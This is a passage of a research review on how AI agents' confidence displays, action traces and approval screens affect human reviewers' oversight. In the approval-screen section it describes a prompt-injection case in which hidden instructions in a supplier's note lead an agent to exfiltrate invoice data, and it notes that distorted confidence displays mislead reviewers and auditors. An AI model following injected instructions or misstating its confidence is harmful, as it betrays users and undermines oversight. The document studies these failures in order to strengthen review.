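*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea with a game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. The player stated how confident they were that it was red, saw the AI's probability of red and could then change the guess. Each point was worth 12 pence.

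The researchers made the AI perfectly calibrated. For every probability it showed, half of the piles had a slightly higher share of red cards than that probability and half had a slightly lower share. They varied alignment by changing which cards players saw. In the misaligned group, they biased the visible cards toward black in the redder piles and toward red in the blacker ones, so among piles with the same AI probability, players tended to be more confident of red when there was less of it. A second group saw a fair sample, and a third saw cards that exaggerated the real difference between piles. Each group had about 100 players.

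When a player's first guess was not the better bet, players in the two aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the better bet than those in the misaligned group. When the first guess was already the better bet, players in the aligned groups were one or two points less likely to keep it. These results support the claim that alignment matters, but the researchers varied alignment by changing the players' own evidence, so the kinds of piles on which players went wrong also differed between groups. That difference may explain part of the effect. The theory also predicts that misalignment lowers the best score a threshold rule can reach, but that score was almost the same in every group, so the players' difficulties must have come mostly from something else.

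A fourth group is more relevant to developers, who can change an agent's numbers but not what the reviewer knows. These players saw cards tilted in the same misleading way as the misaligned group, but the researchers had used data from 302 other people to recalibrate the AI's probabilities separately for four levels of player confidence. Players were about 2 percentage points more likely to finish with the better bet, whether or not they had started with it, though the evidence was strong only for those who had and weak for the rest. The benefit available to developers is therefore small so far, but a better method might help more, because recalibration removed only part of the misalignment.

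### The case for exaggerating

If people give an AI's advice too little weight, showing more confidence than the AI has could correct for this. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) make the best-known case for this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They collected several thousand judgments about paintings, city photographs, sarcasm and incomes. People answered on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own, which they did only about half the time. The "AI" answer was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

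The researchers trained a model to predict how people would respond to advice and used it to find the most helpful distortion. For the answer that the AI favoured, they changed the confidence from $p$ to $q$ using

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, for example, 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%. The best version had a large $\beta$, so it displayed fairly high confidence even for the answers the AI was least sure of.

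The model predicted that exaggerating the displayed confidence would raise people's final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited 50 new Americans for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration helped on nearly all the tasks. British participants did only two tasks, and exaggeration raised their accuracy by 8.5 points on the paintings and 1.7 on the cities. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant.

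These results are hard to reconcile with those of Li and colleagues, who found that overconfidence reduced the benefit of an AI's advice. The results may differ because of how much better the AI was than the people. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments, the AI was right on 78% to 90% of questions, depending on the task, while people alone were right on 64% to 73%. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the AI was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the people.

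Exaggerating the agent's confidence can help or harm, depending on how accurate the agent is compared with the reviewer. Suppose there are two options, the reviewer is right 70% of the time, the agent is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, the agent will be right and the reviewer wrong 27 times, and the reverse will happen 7 times. If exaggeration makes the reviewer switch in an extra fifth of these disagreements, it corrects 5.4 errors and adds 1.4. If the agent is also right only 70% of the time, there are 21 disagreements of each kind, so the reviewer gains nothing. If the agent is right 60% of the time, exaggeration adds more errors than it corrects.

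Even with the better agent, the added errors could matter more than the corrected ones. If each added error does four times as much harm as a corrected one would have, exaggeration leaves the reviewer worse off overall. This is a serious problem for agent review, because the reviewer is there largely to catch the agent's worst mistakes. Fregosi and colleagues raise a similar objection, noting that people in their experiment gave up right answers when the AI was confidently wrong.

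Exaggeration also makes the number misleading for other uses. In the earlier example where a wrong action costs 150 and a check costs 20, a true 80% calls for a check. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, the screen shows 92%, the expected loss appears to be 12, and the reviewer skips the check. Reviewers who calculate the risk correctly suffer most, because the developer chose the distortion for people who underuse the number. The exaggerated number would also mislead an auditor reading the log later or a manager setting a rule for which cases need a second opinion.

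The benefit may not last, either. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people no feedback on individual questions and did not study how they adapted over time. Li and Steyvers found that people who do get feedback learn to discount an overconfident AI. A developer might then exaggerate the AI's confidence further to keep the effect, and reviewers who worked with several agents would have to learn a different discount for each. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it is not yet suitable for practical use.

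The best distortion also depends on its purpose. Understating an AI's confidence was more useful in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), where 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, then worked alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious, another saw well-calibrated ones, and a third saw only its answers. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their estimates became less extreme in general, but they were no better than the other groups at telling which cells were cancerous.

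A company that wanted reviewers to follow a good agent more often would therefore exaggerate the agent's confidence, while one that wanted to train reviewers to judge their own uncertainty might understate it. One number can't do both and still tell reviewers how often the agent is right. The researchers who ran the blood-cell experiment recommend keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any altered signal. The kettle shop, for example, could show the true 80% next to a separate recommendation to check, calculated from the shop's costs. The loan specialists described earlier did better with "above 50%" than with an exact probability, so a display can encourage people to follow an AI without showing a false number.

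## Studies of people reviewing agents' choices

In most experiments so far, people used an AI's advice to answer a question themselves, whereas an agent's reviewer decides whether an action the agent has already chosen should go ahead. No published experiment appears to have tested a confidence display in the most direct way, which would be to give reviewers a series of proposed actions, show or hide the agent's probabilities at random, and count how many bad actions they approved and how many good ones they rejected.

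The study closest to showing reviewers an agent's confidence across its options showed people every move an agent could make, with the probabilities of what would happen next, while they accepted or declined the move it recommended. Other researchers listed alternative actions without probabilities, highlighted the parts of a program that a language model had been unlikely to write, or rearranged the record of an agent's earlier steps. We can learn from these studies how reviewers respond to alternatives, probabilities and evidence separately, but not how they respond to a probability distribution over the agent's actions.

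### Every move and its possible outcomes

Luo, Du and Yang (2020), in *Enhancing autonomy transparency*, had people hunt for gold on a map of 16 squares. Finding the gold earned 500 points, falling into a pit cost 100, and meeting a monster cost 1,000 and ended the game. On each turn an agent recommended a square, and the player could go there or somewhere else. In half of the games, players saw only a star on the recommended square. In the other half, they also saw a list of every square they could move to, with the probabilities of gold, a pit, the monster or nothing, and the expected score. For example, the agent gave a square that might contain a pit but not the monster a one-third chance each of gold, a pit and nothing:

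$$\frac{500 - 100 + 0}{3} \approx 133$$

These probabilities describe what would happen after each move, not how likely the agent was to choose it. A similar display for the kettle agent would show the chance that the customer complains again after a refund and after a replacement.

The researchers analysed the results of 28 players, who trusted the agent more when they had the list. A statistical model linked higher trust to following more recommendations, and following more recommendations to higher scores. But the agent on its own earned 91% of the best possible score on average, so accepting its advice was nearly always sensible, and the experiment can't show whether the list would help anyone reject a bad move. The link between trust and acceptance is also hard to interpret, because players rated their trust after each map, when a good score could already have raised it.

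The agent's probabilities were inaccurate. It gave every square it knew to be safe a 50% chance of gold, although each map had only one gold bar. The researchers had also chosen maps where the gold was never next to the starting square, so if both neighbouring squares were safe on the first move, the list gave each a 50% chance of gold when the true chance was zero. Players still trusted the agent more. They may have liked seeing the alternatives, or just liked that the agent appeared to have reasons.

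Trust kept rising over the five games with the list but did not change significantly without it. Luo and colleagues describe this as faster adjustment of trust, which is fair for such a capable agent, but the same rise would be a problem with a worse one. Showing uncertainty doesn't always increase trust, however. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) reported in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* that making an agent more transparent improved its operators' performance and trust, but that depicting uncertainty could make the system harder to use and less trusted.

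### Judging a game-playing agent from its scores

In a study by Dodge and colleagues, ten people ranked altered tic-tac-toe agents and could see the score of every possible move. One chart had a column for each turn, with the possible moves placed by score and the chosen move in a different colour, so people could see whether the agent had picked one of its best-scoring moves. They could usually tell the best and worst agents from the rest but had trouble with those in the middle.

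Dodge and colleagues propose judging a display by its "explanation resolution", the smallest difference between two agents that people can notice using it. This measure would be useful to a company deciding whether to replace one version of an agent with another. The participants relied on different charts and chose different games to examine, so one chart might not suit every reviewer.

Scores can also help an auditor choose which steps to inspect. Dodge and colleagues mention two published formulas for finding the turns that matter. One subtracts the average score from the best move's score, and the other subtracts the worst score from the best. Suppose the possible moves score 0.5, 0.4 and −0.9 on one turn, and 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4 on another. The gap between best and worst is 1.4 on the first turn and 0.1 on the second, so a mistake could matter a lot on the first turn but would hardly matter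 on the second.

An auditor who used the selection probabilities to look for uncertainty would check the wrong turn. At the agents' temperature of 0.1, the three moves would have probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and almost zero on the first turn, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 on the second. The auditor would therefore check the second turn, where any move would be acceptable.

How people go through the information may matter as much as what is on the screen. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew strategy games to find faults in an agent that played a version of StarCraft II. All participants could see an explanation of the agent's reasoning, drawn from the tree of moves it had considered. Some also followed an after-action review, a method the US Army developed for training soldiers. At each decision, a facilitator reviewed what was supposed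 to happen, and the participant then described what had happened, why, and what they had learned.

Participants who followed the review were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, and located faults more precisely. Both groups had the same explanation, so the improvement came from the review process. A shop couldn't hold a guided discussion of every refund, but it might get some of the benefit by asking reviewers to write down what they would do before showing them the agent's choice.

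Khanna and colleagues distinguish between a failure, which is a bad decision, and a fault, which is the mistaken reasoning behind it. A reviewer who approves single actions mainly needs to catch failures, while an auditor also wants to find faults before they cause failures. Suppose the kettle agent correctly proposes a refund but gives refusal a probability of 0.02 whether or not the receipt looks forged. The refund is not a failure, but the agent has a fault that could matter on the next claim. An auditor could discover the fault by comparing full distributions across claims, but not by looking only at the chosen actions and their probabilities.

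### The paths an agent did not take

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent how much aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent returns a price that matches the aquarium's website, and the teacher has it buy the tickets. On arrival, the teacher has to pay a surcharge because the agent assumed that all the children lived in the state. The agent could have been very confident in the price, and rightly so if most visiting schools are local. The teacher needed to know that there was another price and what it depended on.

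To test whether seeing alternative analyses helps, the researchers recruited 48 people who knew some statistics and showed them an agent's analyses of two questions. One was whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and the other was whether size affects the chance of winning in fights between capuchin monkeys. Each question had nine defensible analyses, with results ranging from a negative effect to a positive one. Participants gave their best guess and a range of plausible values, looked at the agent's work and answered again. They saw a single analysis for one question and either three or all nine for the other.

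The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result with a formula called weight of advice:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{displayed result} - \text{first guess}}$$

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the result, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. If someone starts with a guess of 0, sees a single result of 4 and changes the guess to 2, the weight is 0.5. If the same person instead sees results of −2, 1 and 4 and moves halfway to the middle one, the final guess is 0.5 and the weight on the result of 4 is 0.125.

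Seeing several analyses reduced the weight on an extreme result by about 0.28, a standardised effect of −0.63. People's final guesses were also closer to the median of the nine results (an effect of −0.38). They spent about 138 seconds longer on the analyses and found the task more demanding. (The researchers left out weights below −0.5 or above 1.5, which they had not planned to do when they registered the experiment.)

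These numbers overstate what a typical reviewer would gain, because the single analysis was always the one with the lowest or highest result of the nine. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues chose extreme results to test whether people would anchor on them, but an agent that chose a more typical analysis would have misled people much less. Some of the effect is also almost automatic, because people who see several results have other numbers to move towards, as in the example above. Neither question had a known right answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

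Surprisingly, participants' ranges of plausible values hardly widened when they saw several analyses instead of one (an effect of 0.09), even though they had just seen reasonable analyses reach opposite conclusions. Seeing the alternatives changed what participants believed more than how sure they were. A reviewer who sees several options might likewise reconsider the agent's choice without becoming more willing to have it checked.

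The display had no probabilities, and the researchers gave every analysis equal weight. The number of analyses that find a positive effect depends on how finely the analysts divided their choices, so six positive results out of nine would not make a positive effect 67% likely. The same problem arises when someone splits the kettle agent's refund option in two. Two participants wanted to know which analysis the agent preferred. A confidence distribution would show this, but it might also draw their attention back to a single answer and undo some of the benefit.

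Showing people nine analyses had little more effect than showing them three. Those who saw nine gave an extreme result slightly less weight (an effect of −0.20) and took 26 seconds longer, but both differences could be due to chance. With only 24 people in each group, a moderate benefit is still possible. The three analyses were also the ones with the lowest, median and highest results, and an agent's three most probable options might not cover the possibilities nearly as well. For a kettle claim, they could be a card refund, store credit and a replacement, which would leave out refusal, the option that matters most if the agent is wrong.

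A good reason to list alternatives, even without probabilities, is that people rarely think of them. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six participants suggested a specific variable or statistical model the agent could have used instead. Another ten wanted to change the variables or the model but didn't say how.

### Highlighting what the model was unlikely to write

A coding agent's choices include every word and symbol of the program it writes. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlighting the uncertain ones helps programmers find mistakes. The 30 participants worked for a large technology company and had used Python before. Each corrected three short programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, with up to ten minutes per program.

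One program had no highlights. In another, the researchers highlighted every token that Codex had given a probability below about 69%. In the third, they highlighted the tokens that at least four of six other programmers had changed when correcting the same code. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of text across the three tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned the methods to the programs.

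| | No highlights | Tokens Codex was unlikely to generate | Tokens programmers were likely to edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Participants who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests the final program passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting improbable tokens did not help on any measure. Participants finished significantly faster when the highlights showed likely edits than when they showed improbable tokens. The differences in test results could be due to chance, though they were in the same direction on all three tasks.

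The highlights on improbable tokens were often in the wrong places. One program converted numbers to base 7 and needed only one change to pass the tests, which was to remove an extra 0. Codex had been confident about the 0 but less so about perfectly good words such as "if" and "return", where it could have continued in some other way. In another program, the highlights missed a wrong function name and several words that don't exist in Python. (They did catch one real mistake in the third.)

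The probability that a model selects an option can differ from the probability that the option is correct. If a programmer could equally well call a variable "total", "sum", "count" or "result", a model might give each name 25%, although all four would work. Similarly, if a screen flagged an agent's low-probability choices, the reviewer would end up checking choices where any option would work, and the screen would not flag a serious mistake that the agent was very likely to make.

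People seem to notice when highlights are uninformative, and to change their behaviour only when a highlight marks something they can see a reason to change. Participants left 74% of the improbable tokens unchanged when they were highlighted and 77% when they weren't. For tokens likely to be edited, they left only 35% unchanged when highlighted, compared with 54% without highlights.

An agent's developer could build a similar signal for actions by recording how often reviewers change actions of each kind. This would be closer to the probability of correctness that reviewers want. But Vasconcelos and colleagues had ideal conditions because their earlier programmers had corrected exactly the same code, whereas a developer would have to predict edits to actions nobody has reviewed yet. The signal would also reflect reviewers' habits, since it would flag choices they change as a matter of taste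 and miss mistakes they don't notice.

Highlights also can't mark missing code. The base 7 program failed to handle one unusual case, which the tests did not cover. Of the nine participants who saw likely edits highlighted, three removed the extra 0 but missed this second problem. About as many people missed it without those highlights, but the three submitted their code sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average. Several participants said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct. Similarly, a confidence distribution can't show reviewers the right action if it isn't among the listed options.

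When asked about other designs, almost all participants disliked the idea of exact probabilities, which they found hard to interpret and too much to read while programming. The chatbot users described earlier preferred percentages, but they were looking at one number for a whole answer. The programmers did not want a single score for the whole program either, because it would not tell them where to look. They also saw little use in a list of alternative tokens, since typing a correction was quicker, but some would have liked alternatives for whole lines or blocks of code. This suggests an agent should show alternatives for the decision a reviewer has to make, such as "refund" or "replacement", and not for each word of the message to the customer.

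In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing people a language model's uncertainty about individual tokens made them agree with the model more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Showing uncertainty about the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Showing uncertainty about the relations within an answer had the same effect and also led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have used the uncertainty information as a substitute for checking.

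### Reading the record of an agent's steps

Many agents give reviewers an action trace, a step-by-step record of what they did and why. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people use these records to find mistakes. The studies used an agent that browses websites, and each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

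In the first study, one task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, but only three of the participants in those attempts noticed. Showing low confidence next to the estimated price might have warned the others, though the researchers did not test this.

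The second study compared three summaries of an agent's work: a flowchart of its actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so the figures are only roughly comparable. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. People can easily see from a flowchart that the agent visited the right website, but not that it misread the page.

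In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the trace and linked each requirement to the step that supported it. They compared this screen with the original.

| | Original trace | Trace with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

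The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either screen, and that the two judgments were right answers they rejected when using the original. The checklist therefore helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The size of that increase in confidence is very uncertain because it is based on only 11 answers in each condition.

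The checklist's green ticks may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. One participant remarked that the screen showed no level of confidence and made everything it ticked seem completely certain. Replacing the ticks with probabilities might help, but only if the agent gives lower probabilities to the requirements it has got wrong.

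Participants were more enthusiastic about the list of assumptions because it pointed to other ways of doing the task. One said that without such a list, an agent's citations make people follow the agent's line of thought. This fits the path map experiment, in which people rarely came up with alternatives unprompted.

*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) suggests that an agent's uncertainty would be of limited use to a reviewer deciding which steps of a long trace to check. The researchers tried four kinds of automatic correction at every step of each trajectory and recorded how much each correction changed the final score. Uncertainty helped to identify trajectories that would fail, but the most uncertain steps were hardly more likely than others to be ones where a correction helped. For example, a step can be uncertain because the whole task is hopeless, in which case correcting it achieves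 nothing.

The best measure also depended on the purpose. The model's estimate of whether its own output was true was one of the worst ways to detect failing trajectories, but ranking steps by that estimate agreed most consistently with where corrections helped. No people took part, and a human reviewer might correct things an automatic method can't. Still, a developer who wants to direct reviewers to particular steps should test both whether the uncertainty predicts failure and whether checking those steps improves the outcome.

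### Approval screens

A reviewer who approves actions one at a time often sees little of what came before. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing problems with people's files. Human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31 cases the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

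Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied actions that look harmless unless the reviewer knows about earlier steps. In one example, a user asks an agent to check some invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but the file contains the data the user said not to send.

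The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them 12 requests to approve or deny, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens. The first showed only a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third and fourth also included the user's original instructions and a record of the agent's earlier steps. The third listed those steps in chronological order. The fourth, called the consequence screen, connected the same facts in a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the relevant steps.

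| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instructions and steps in order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Organising those facts by consequence seems to have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment for differences between tasks, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the list of steps, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Reviewers also took about five seconds less per decision with the consequence screen. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests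 with either screen, so a one-sentence statement may be too short to explain the most complicated cases.

Reviewers with the consequence screen were right about 81% of the requests, compared with 68% for those with the short description. This comparison depends heavily on the fact that half of the requests were unsafe. If only one request in 100 were unsafe and people approved the same share of each kind, overall accuracy would be 86% with the consequence screen and 91% with the short description. For every 100 requests, the consequence screen would prevent about 0.3 unsafe approvals and cause about six more needless rejections. It would be worth using only if an unsafe approval did at least 19 times as much harm as a needless rejection, before counting the extra reading time. That could easily be true for leaked financial data but not for a kettle refund. (The difference in needless rejections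 could be due to chance, and people might also become less careful if they almost never saw an unsafe request.)

None of the screens showed how confident the agent was, and a single number would probably have done little to expose the invoice problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a calibrated probability is of little use if people can't tell whether it refers to the facts, the risk of the action or the reliability of the plan. The agent could be 99% sure that it had the auditor's correct address, and be right. It might also be very confident that sending the file was the proper next step, since it had already accepted the hidden instructions as part of its task. The consequence screen avoids this problem by using a separate program that records what the agent did and ignores the agent's own description.

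Reviewers also became better at judging their own decisions. The Brier score for their stated confidence fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the consequence screen. Part of the drop came from reviewers being right more often, but it shows that they can get better at judging their own reliability even when the agent gives them no probabilities.

The program behind the screen could also block actions by itself. In a separate test without reviewers, it detected 89% of 120 violations. When the researchers used it to block one agent's suspicious actions, the share of runs in which an unsafe action went through fell from 43% to 5%, with little loss of legitimate work. The program returns "unknown" when it lacks the evidence to classify an action. The version in this test blocked those actions too, but a company could send them to a person instead. That reviewer would need evidence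 from another source, because the program's records would be incomplete.
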